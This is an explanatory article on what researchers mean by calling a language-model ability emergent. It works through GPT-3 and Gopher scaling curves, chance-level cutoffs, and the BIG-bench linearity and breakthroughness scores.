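# Criteria for calling a language model ability emergent

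## Scaling curves and what calling an ability emergent can mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Larger models are steadily better at predicting text, but the score on a particular task can stay near zero across a series of increasingly large models and then rise most of the way to a perfect score in the next one. Researchers call such an ability "emergent", but they mean several different things by the word. Evidence that settles whether an ability is emergent in one sense may not settle whether it is emergent in another.

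The word "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that in that field it applies to a system that can be described in a new and simpler way at a higher level, as a fluid can be without tracking its molecules. This definition does not require anything to change abruptly. The subject here is only the tests researchers use to decide whether to call a language model's ability emergent.

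### Parameters, compute and loss

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. They start at random values, and training adjusts them over a large body of text so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models this way at OpenAI for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with broadly the same method and data.

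Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs. Brown and colleagues estimate it by counting six operations per parameter for each training token. Two are the multiplication and addition that use the parameter, and the other four go into calculating how to adjust it. For the largest model, the estimate is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

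Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts general text, so lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over a large sample of text.

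A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to parameters, data or compute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the form L(N) = (N/c)^α for illustration, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. With a hypothetical α of −0.08, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83, so a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Such a law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe fits that hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. The GPT-3 family stayed close to the line for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the earlier data. But the formula predicts only loss, so it can't be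 used on its own to calculate how many arithmetic problems a model will get right.

### From a model's output to a score

Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The work that started the argument over emergence, at least, usually used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts some solved examples before the question in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. A model's score can depend heavily on how it is prompted. On three-digit addition, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 34% right with no solved examples, 65.5% with one, and about 80% with 50.

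Marking rules differ too. Exact match gives credit only if the whole output equals the target, so if the answer is 1,208, a model gets no credit for either 1,207 or 9. Multiple-choice grading gives credit if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other. A third approach records the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking the output right or wrong.

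The choice of metric can make the same improvement look sudden or gradual. Suppose four models of increasing size answer a question with four options. They give the correct option probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while the most tempting wrong option stays at 0.35. Multiple-choice grading gives scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The log-likelihood improves at every step, from −2.3 to −1.6, −1.2 and −0.9. Log-likelihood is a continuous metric, meaning it changes gradually with the model's probabilities. The Brier score is another. In its simplest form, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and here it falls from 0.81 to 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Schaeffer and colleagues use this contrast to object that the researcher's metric creates the jump.

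Any score also needs a chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Ganguli and colleagues report that in DeepMind's Gopher family, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. Guessing would earn 25%, so a score of 30% is only a little better than chance and doesn't mean the model knows a third of the material.

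Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Ganguli and colleagues cite work on systems that learn to play Atari games, where changing only the seed was enough to prevent results from being reproduced. Repeating a large language model run is expensive. When Brown and colleagues found a bug in their filter for removing test questions from the training data, the cost kept them from retraining, and they report results for one model at each size.

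### GPT-3 on three-digit addition

One data series from that family comes up often in the debate about emergence, and much of the argument started from it. Brown and colleagues made 2,000 addition questions from random pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 999 and marked the answers by exact match. Ganguli and colleagues summarised the few-shot results in 2022: under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The full series is below, with the counts that the percentages imply.

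| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% |

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the sum.

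A scaling curve plots such a series, with a measure of scale on the horizontal axis, the score on the vertical axis, and one dot for each model. The largest model here is 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and on a linear axis the seven smaller models would crowd into the leftmost 8% of the plot. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

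That solves the crowding but can make steady growth look sudden. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) illustrates this with an invented model whose accuracy is Y = 25 + 0.3X, where X is parameters in billions. Going from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters adds 0.27 points, from 1 to 10 billion adds 2.7, and from 10 to 100 billion adds 27. These ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic axis, so the line looks almost flat and then rises steeply, even though every extra billion parameters adds the same 0.3 points.

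The GPT-3 series also bends on a linear axis, however. Its score rises by about 0.1 points per additional billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, by 1.2 per billion between 6.7 and 13 billion, and by 0.44 per billion between 13 and 175 billion. This fits the reply that Jason Wei, who led the best-known paper on emergent abilities, gave to people who attributed the apparent jumps to the choice of axis. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replotted a related arithmetic benchmark on a linear axis, and the spike was still there.

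Where the curve is steepest depends on whether model size is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear axis. The score rises at a rate of 26 points per tenfold increase in size between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and 64 points per tenfold increase between 13 and 175 billion, so the second segment is steeper on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the first segment is steeper.

### Four claims about one curve

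Someone who calls three-digit addition an emergent ability of GPT-3 may be making any of four claims:

- Presence: small models lack the ability and large ones have it.
- Sharpness: most of the rise happens over a short stretch of the scale axis.
- Discontinuity: the underlying curve has a true jump, so that two models on either side of it would differ by a fixed amount however close they were in size.
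- Unpredictability: nobody could have extrapolated the large model's score from the scores of smaller ones.

Writers tend to combine these criteria, though the standard definition, from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), refers only to whether an ability is present. Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as the defining properties. Windows on Theory's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) likewise combines a sharp rise on a logarithmic compute axis with not knowing how to predict it. Ganguli and colleagues write that capabilities can appear "abruptly and discontinuously", which conflates sharpness with discontinuity.

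Other uses of "emergent" have nothing to do with scale. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found that some researchers call a property emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, and others because the model learned it from its pretraining data. These uses can be set aside because they are claims about where an ability came from, which no scaling curve can settle.

Four invented curves show that each of the four claims about scale can hold without the other three. In each row, only the named claim holds. Scores are percentages, and the task has a chance level of zero.

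| Claim that holds | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Sharpness | 20.05 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 32.8 | 71.2 |
| Discontinuity | 40 | 42 | 44 | 49 | 51 | 53 |
| Unpredictability | 40 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 44 |

In the presence row, the smallest model cannot do the task at all and the largest gets half of it right. But each doubling adds ten points, so a straight line through the first three models' scores would predict the rest.

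The sharpness row starts at 20%, so the ability is present from the beginning. Three quarters of the total gain comes in the last doubling, but the curve is smooth. The score is 20 plus 0.05 times the square of the size in billions, so each gain is four times the previous one. Exact scores for the first four models would have been enough to predict the other two. Such exact scores would be hard to get in practice, because the first gain is only 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from noise on a test of ordinary size.

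In the example for the discontinuity row, the developer gives every model above 6 billion parameters a longer input window, and 3% of the questions are too long for the shorter one. Each doubling adds two points, and crossing 6 billion adds three more. This jump is real, but small and predictable. The rule about input windows proves that it exists. The six scores alone do not, because a rise from 44 to 49 could also be a slightly steeper part of a smooth curve.

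In the unpredictability row, the score never changes by more than four points per doubling. Extending the trend of the first three models gives 60% at 32 billion parameters, but the model of that size scores 44%.

GPT-3's addition scores fit the criteria of presence and sharpness best, but applying even those two requires a convention. The most common sum of two random numbers between 0 and 999 is 999, which occurs one time in a thousand, so a program that always answered 999 would expect about 2 correct out of 2,000. The smallest model got 3, about what guessing would give. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, which is very hard to attribute to luck, so the ability was absent there only if a score below 1% counts as absence. Calling the rise sharp requires a similar decision, because 72 of the 80 percentage points are gained between two neighbouring models that differ in size by a factor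 of more than 13.

The series provides almost no evidence about discontinuity, because the family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The last two points fit a curve that passes smoothly through 40% at 50 billion, but they also fit one that stays near 10% until 100 billion and then jumps. Rogers and Luccioni expect that models of intermediate size would show a smooth transition, which is plausible, but these eight scores are not evidence for or against it.

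How predictable an ability is depends on which results the forecaster has and how they extrapolate from them. The model with 175 billion parameters scored 80%. With only the six smallest models, a straight line on the logarithmic axis gives a forecast of about 1.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter model added, a line through the last two points gives about 38%. On an ordinary axis, a line through the same two points passes 100% well before 175 billion parameters.

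## Emergent as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones

The standard wording of this criterion comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They adapted it from a looser idea, rooted in the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that a change in quantity can produce a change in the kind of behaviour. For few-shot prompting, they specify that performance stays random up to some scale and then rises to well above random. They add that nobody would have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models, a claim they introduce in the abstract with "Thus", as though it followed from the definition.

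The definition is appealing partly because it needs little data. Anyone with a few models' scores and the chance level can apply it, regardless of the curve's shape between those models.

The strongest reason to care about the pattern comes from Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its results show that a lack of improvement across smaller models doesn't prove that more scale won't help. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and neither did Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. That might have worked, but Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, beat guessing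 with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

TruthfulQA provides one of the clearest examples. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely, and guessing would earn 22.6% on the multiple-choice version. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested the Gopher family on it with ten solved examples in the prompt. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 22.0%, the 7.1-billion model 22.9%, and the 280-billion model 43.7%. With 817 questions, chance alone moves a guesser's score by about 1.5 points either way, so only the largest model did detectably better than guessing.

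### Entries in the table

Wei and colleagues collected such cases in a table, with the smallest model in which they count each ability as present. These are some of the entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a scratchpad for 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
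| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

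The table records where performance first rises above chance, and at that point it can still be far too low to rely on. In the entry for three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model answered only 8.4% of additions correctly.

The scratchpad and chain-of-thought entries meet a different criterion. Both techniques get a model to write out intermediate steps, scratchpads through extra training and chain-of-thought through examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it helps large enough models but has no effect on smaller ones or makes them worse. For example, instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at 68 billion.

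This criterion compares performance across model sizes with and without a technique, rather than comparing performance with chance. Suppose three models of increasing size score 40%, 50% and 60% without the technique and 35%, 50% and 75% with it. The technique counts as emergent because it helps only the largest model, even though the smallest could already do the task reasonably well. Whether it counts also depends on the baseline. If someone found a better ordinary prompt that raised the largest model's score to 75% without the technique, the technique would no longer help at any size.

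TruthfulQA meets both criteria. Adding ten solved examples to the prompt left the accuracy of Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter model almost unchanged (23.0% to 22.9%) but raised that of the 280-billion-parameter model from 29.5% to 43.7%. The few-shot prompt is therefore itself a technique that improves accuracy only in the largest model.

### Why unpredictability does not follow

An ability that climbs from zero in even steps is easy to forecast, and one that first stays near zero in several models sometimes is too. Suppose a task has a chance level of zero, and models with 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 billion parameters score 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.8%, 3.2%, 12.8% and 51.2%. The three smallest score under 1%, a level at which Wei and colleagues treated GPT-3's smaller models as unable to add, while the largest gets about half the questions right. But the percentage score is always 0.05 times the number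 of parameters in billions, so plotting score against size on linear axes gives a straight line. On a test of 10,000 questions, the three smallest models would get about 5, 20 and 80 right, and a line fitted to those results would usually predict the largest model's score to within ten percentage points.

A defender of the "Thus" could object that these small models are not really at chance. If a model scores exactly what guessing would earn, there is no trend to extrapolate. On that reading the inference is sound, and Wei and colleagues do write of "simply" extrapolating. But then it rules out only forecasts that extrapolate the smaller models' scores. Someone might still predict the ability from another model family, or from the probabilities a model gives to correct answers. Wei and colleagues found that these probabilities improved on six tasks while the scores were still near random.

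Forecasters predicted progress on one of the benchmarks in the table, MMLU, fairly well. Rae and colleagues report that in September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, six to eighteen months earlier than they predicted, but they did not expect scores to stay near chance. They were predicting the best result from any system by a given date, not the result of a Gopher model of a given size, so their forecast doesn't show that Gopher's own curve was predictable. It does show that an ability can be absent from a family's small models and still be expected in a large one.

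There is also an awkward consequence if unpredictability is part of the definition. Someone who found a way to forecast three-digit addition would thereby stop it from being emergent, although no model's score would have changed. Wei and colleagues list the prediction of emergence as a goal for future research, which makes sense only if an ability can be both emergent and predictable. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, keeps the two apart in general. McKenzie's defining mark is novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it. (The match with language models is loose, since a small model is not a part of a large one.)

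### How low a score counts as absent

A score of zero does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the test may have too few questions to reveal a low success rate. If a model has a 0.5% chance of answering each question correctly, the probability that it misses all of n independent questions is 0.995ⁿ, which is about 0.61 for 100 questions and about 0.007 for 1,000.

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, except that a score has to be distinguished from guessing instead of from zero. On a test of n questions with four options each, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). To rule out luck, a model usually has to score at least about two standard errors above 25%. That margin is the test's resolution, the smallest difference in score it can show.

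| Questions | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% scores zero | Lead over 25% needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.85 | 15 points |
| 100 | 0.61 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 2.7 points |
| 14,079 | practically 0 | 0.7 points |

These sizes are realistic. Wei and colleagues classify a task on logical arguments as emergent that has only 32 questions, and they warn that its curve may be noisy. The MMLU test set has 14,079 questions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). If GPT-3's addition test had had 100 questions instead of 2,000, the six smallest models would have got about three right in total, and most would probably have scored zero.

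A long test does not settle the matter either, as MMLU shows. Wei and colleagues write that models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing on average. Ganguli and colleagues describe the Gopher models under 6 billion as a little better than chance. The scores are:

| Family | Parameters | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 417 million | 25.7% |
| Gopher | 1.4 billion | 27.3% |
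| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 29.5% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 60.0% |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% |

Ganguli and colleagues describe Gopher's results more accurately. Even if every subject had only the minimum of 100 questions and counted equally in the average, the standard error would be under 0.6 points, so luck can't plausibly explain 27.3%, let alone 29.5%. The scores also rise with each increase in model size. For GPT-3, Wei and colleagues are more accurate. Its three smaller models show no trend, and a one-point lead might come from a preference for one answer letter, since a model that always answers B scores whatever share of the correct answers are B. Hendrycks and colleagues call these three scores near random, which seems fair.

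Whether a Gopher model counts as having the ability therefore depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is a score of 26%, the ability appears at 1.4 billion parameters. With a cutoff of 28% it appears at 7.1 billion, and with 30% at 280 billion. The model size at which the ability appears thus varies by a factor of 200 on the same data. The lowest cutoff also leaves only one model with near-random performance, which is hardly enough to show a plateau.

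Wei and colleagues never state a cutoff, but their decisions imply a range. They treat an ability as present at 8.4% on three-digit addition, where guessing scores almost zero, and as absent at 4.5 points above chance on MMLU. They also discount the score of about 55% that GPT-3 got on Word in Context when given more solved examples, partly because it did not hold up on the test set. Guessing scores 50% on that task. Any cutoff from a little over 5 to about 8 points above chance would reproduce all three decisions. A cutoff in that range is reasonable for "well above random", but too high to support the claim that the smaller models do no better than guessing.

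Averages also hide some tasks on which smaller models already do well. On MMLU's high school statistics questions, the four Gopher models scored 38.4%, 25.5%, 47.2% and 50.0%, from smallest to largest. The third model, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored almost as high as the largest, which is 40 times its size.

### The list of 137 abilities

After the paper, its lead author, Wei, compiled a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It includes 67 tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests; 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects; 7 individual tasks from other papers; and 12 prompting strategies. Each entry gives the model in which the ability first appeared.

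The BIG-bench entries come from an appendix to the paper, where two of the co-authors classified 210 tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly increasing and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, for instance because the task had too few questions or scores were unrelated to model size. Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" is open to interpretation, but argue that any fixed rule would have involved the same subjectivity. The two co-authors worked together until they agreed on every task they labelled emergent. The list is therefore more careful than one person's impressions, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would have disagreed.

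Arithmetic tasks appear in every category. "Simple arithmetic" is listed as smoothly increasing, "modified arithmetic" as emergent, and "multistep arithmetic" as flat. The task named "arithmetic" is grouped with the remaining tasks, with a note that it emerged at 1 billion parameters. Because the labels apply to particular tests, it would be hard to tell from them whether arithmetic is an emergent ability of language models.

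Labels such as "emergent" and "smoothly increasing" apply to particular model families. Wei lists StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, as emergent in the largest GPT-3 model. In the Gopher family, the score on that task rises from 46% at 44 million parameters to 61% at 280 billion, gaining at most five points from one model size to the next. The two judges called another task, Riddle Sense, smoothly increasing, but the Gopher models scored between 23% and 34% up to 7.1 billion parameters and 68% at 280 billion.

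Of the list's 118 BIG-bench and MMLU entries, 92 first appear in the largest member of a model family: 44 in Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters, 25 in PaLM at 540 billion, 15 in GPT-3 at 175 billion and 8 in LaMDA at 137 billion. For these, "present in larger models" means present in one larger model from that family. Three other entries are hard to reconcile with the definition because they first appear in PaLM's smallest version, which has 8 billion parameters, after much larger models from other families had failed.

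### The threshold is not a fixed property of the ability

Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". They expect better training data, for example, to lower it, and say they are not claiming that any ability requires a specific scale. Their table supports this, since it lists MMLU three times with three different model sizes.

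Their clearest example of a threshold that fell is instruction following, which first seemed to need 68 billion parameters. Another group soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and a training method based on human feedback then let a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones in people's ratings. A comparable case comes from MMLU, on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a family of models with extra training on other question-answering datasets. Its smallest member, with 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%, nearly as high as Gopher with 7.1 billion.

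The wording of the prompt can determine whether there is a threshold. The TruthfulQA scores of 22.0%, 22.9% and 43.7% come from prompts with the answer options and ten solved examples. Rae and colleagues also tested the same three models with the benchmark's original prompt, which has no solved examples for this task and does not show the options. The scores then rose modestly and fairly evenly, from 22.5% to 25.3% to 27.3%. Those scores alone would give no reason to include TruthfulQA in a table of emergent abilities.

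A complete claim that an ability is present has to specify the model family, the prompt, the test and the cutoff. For example, "Three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" is shorthand for a result about GPT-3, tested on 2,000 questions with 50 solved examples in the prompt, where 8% accuracy counts as having the ability. Absence is provisional too. Wei and colleagues describe the tasks on which no model did better than chance as prime candidates for future emergence, though they add that some abilities may never appear.

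### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat this as the standard definition, but they often change it by adding other claims. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) call it the most used definition in the academic literature and quote it together with the sentences on extrapolation and near-random performance. They then describe emergent abilities as appearing abruptly instead of improving gradually, which adds sharpness to the criteria of presence in larger models and unpredictability. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) likewise combines the definition and the remark about extrapolation into one statement.

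Other papers drop the requirement that the ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines emergent abilities as those that "appear suddenly at specific scale thresholds rather than improving gradually". An ability that rose from 0% to 50% in equal steps would meet the original definition but not this one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) attributes to the 2022 work a definition based on what "cannot be linearly extrapolated" from smaller models. An ability that scored 20%, 21%, 23%, 27% and 35% at equal steps in model size would meet that definition, even though the smallest model already has the ability and each gain is simply double the last.

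*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines emergence by whether a capability is present, without requiring that smaller models lack it. It studies Pythia, a family of small language models, and tests each model on a prompt with one correct next token. A capability has emerged in a model of a given size and seed if the model's most probable next token is the correct one at the end of training. This criterion avoids having to decide what counts as near-random performance. But a model meets it whether it barely prefers the correct token or is almost certain of it, and the result applies to a single training run rather than to a model size.

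## The BIG-bench linearity and breakthroughness scores

Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-bench tasks into emergent and smoothly increasing by looking at their performance curves. With a formula, everyone would at least get the same answer from the same data, and the BIG-bench paper proposes two. The linearity score is high when performance rises in even steps from one model to the next. The breakthroughness score is high when most steps are tiny compared with the total improvement.

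BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is large enough to need such formulas. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes it as 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. The tasks include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many have several metrics and results from several model families, so there are far more performance curves than tasks.

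### How the scores work

Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues introduced the scores in their 2022 paper on BIG-bench, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate both. Put the models of one family in order of size, and let y be the list of their scores on one task. Both formulas start from the signed range:

I(y) = sign(position of highest score − position of lowest score) × (highest score − lowest score)

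The sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst one, and negative if it is smaller, as when performance falls with scale. Each formula then divides this range by a typical step, where a step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring models:

Linearity: L = I(y) / √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness: B = I(y) / √(median of the squared steps)

A single big step raises the mean a lot, especially after squaring, but has little effect on the median as long as clearly more than half of the steps are small. A curve that is flat except for one big rise therefore has a low linearity score and a high breakthroughness score.

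Suppose five models score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The range is 0.8 and every step is 0.2, so the mean and the median of the squared steps are both 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so both scores are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Now suppose the models score 0, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.80. The range is still 0.8, but the steps are 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.79. Three of the squared steps are 0.0001 and the fourth is 0.6241. Their mean is 0.1561, and its square root is 0.395, so linearity is about 2.0. Their median is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, so breakthroughness is 80.

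A series that rises in equal steps gets the number of models minus one on both scores, and no series of the same length can have a higher linearity. If a series is flat except for one step, its linearity is the square root of the number of steps. Linearity is therefore hard to compare between families with different numbers of models. A single jump across the 13 LaMDA models that Wei and colleagues list would get √12, or about 3.5, while equal steps across the four Gopher models in the earlier MMLU table would get only 3.

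Breakthroughness has no upper limit. If more than half of the steps are zero, the median is zero and the formula divides by zero. This can easily happen on a short test. On the BIG-bench task with 32 questions, if four models got 8 questions right and a fifth got 9, three of the four steps would be zero, and the one extra correct answer would make the score infinite or undefined, depending on the software.

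### Small changes to the data

The second example above looks like a textbook case of emergence, but its breakthroughness score of 80 depends heavily on details that have little to do with the jump:

| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.80 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 0, 0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.80 | 2.0 | 800 |
| 0, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.40, 0.80 | 3.2 | 80 |
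| 0, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.27, 0.53, 0.80 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the small models' scores vary by 0.001 instead of 0.01, and breakthroughness rises tenfold. The large model is no better than in the first row, and the two curves would look identical on a plot.

The third and fourth rows add models inside the gap. One extra model, at 0.40, leaves breakthroughness at 80, because three of the five steps are still tiny. With two extra models, at 0.27 and 0.53, three of the six steps are large. The median squared step is then halfway between the squares of a tiny step and a large one, so breakthroughness falls to 4.3. It should fall, because the rise is less abrupt than it first seemed, but it should probably have fallen after the first extra model too.

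The last row drops two of the small models. With three models there are only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so linearity and breakthroughness are always equal. Wei and colleagues list three sizes of PaLM, so breakthroughness can't distinguish a jump from a steady rise in that family. It can even be higher for a steady rise than for a jump. On TruthfulQA, the three Gopher models' scores jump at the largest size when the prompt includes solved examples and rise fairly evenly with the original prompt, but breakthroughness is 1.5 for the jump and 2.0 for the even rise.

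The wobble among small models often comes from the test and not from the models. Suppose that every model but the largest guesses independently on a test with four options per question, and the largest gets everything right. The range is about 75 points. The typical step between two guessing models depends only on the number of questions:

| Questions | Typical step between guessing models | Approximate breakthroughness |
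|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 180 |

Each row has the same models and the same jump. Real models may make similar guesses, which would shrink the steps and raise the scores, but the scores would still depend on test length. Neither formula has a term for error bars, so the scores don't show whether the small steps were real.

### The scores on GPT-3 and Gopher

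GPT-3's results on three-digit addition have a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of 321. With eight models, a curve that rises in equal steps would score 7 on both measures, and a flat curve with one jump would have a linearity of 2.6. By this standard, the addition curve is close to a single jump, which is consistent with its reputation for abruptness.

A chance difference of one or two correct answers could easily have changed the breakthroughness score of 321 substantially. The numbers of correct answers out of 2,000 differ between neighbouring models by 6, 3, 5, 4, 3, 150 and 1,440, ignoring signs. The median difference is 5 and the range of the counts is 1,605, so breakthroughness is 1,605 / 5. If the 760-million-parameter model had got 8 right instead of 6, the median difference would have been 4 and the score 401. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model had got 12 right instead of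 11, the median difference would have been 6 and the score 268.

The score also depends on which small models the developer trained. Removing the two smallest leaves breakthroughness at 320, but removing the third smallest as well lowers it to 15, because only two of the four remaining steps are small. A series that started at 1.3 billion parameters would therefore score about 20 times lower, even though it would show the same jump from 8% to 80% after a shorter plateau.

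Neither formula uses the sizes of the models, only their order. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters counts the same as the step from 13 to 175 billion, although the first roughly doubles the size and the second multiplies it by more than 13. This can greatly affect the scores. For example, the invented model from Mind Matters has an accuracy that forms a straight line when plotted against size on an ordinary axis. At GPT-3's eight sizes, the model would score between 25.0% and 28.9% up to 13 billion parameters and then 77.5% at 175 billion. These results give it a breakthroughness of 125 and a linearity of 2.9, which is almost the same linearity as the addition results.

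A logarithmic axis reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose performance rises by exactly 20 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Four models, each larger than the last by the same factor, would have a linearity and a breakthroughness of 3. But the four Gopher models in the MMLU table are unevenly spaced, with a particularly wide gap before the largest. At their sizes, the same straight line has a linearity of 2.7 and a breakthroughness of 4.0.

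The formulas for linearity and breakthroughness don't include the chance level. Subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from every score on a four-option test leaves each step and the range unchanged. On MMLU, Gopher's smaller models were already rising above chance and GPT-3's were not, yet their breakthroughness scores are close, at 16 for Gopher and 17 for GPT-3.

Breakthroughness also does not depend on how high the final score is in absolute terms. Dividing all five scores in the original example by ten gives 0, 0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.08, and breakthroughness is still 80. An improvement counts as "large" relative to the typical step, so a model can have high breakthroughness on a task that it nearly always fails.

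### How researchers have used them

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) contains the most direct test of the scores as a way to sort tasks. Xia and colleagues studied OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt, to compare tasks on which performance improves steadily with tasks on which it breaks through.

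They found the two formulas "not sufficient" for identifying the trends, so they also checked the curves by hand. This left 12 linearity tasks and 6 breakthroughness tasks. They don't explain why the formulas fell short. One likely cause is that the tests were short. They used only tasks with fewer than 1,000 questions, so guessing alone would change the score by a point or more from one model to the next. Six models also give only five such changes, so the median is just the third smallest.

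(Anyone who wants to calculate the scores should avoid copying the formulas from this paper. A misprint in the sign term subtracts a quantity from itself, which would make every score zero, and the paper does not define the n in the mean. It has to be the number of steps, not the number of models, for an evenly rising series of five to get 4.)

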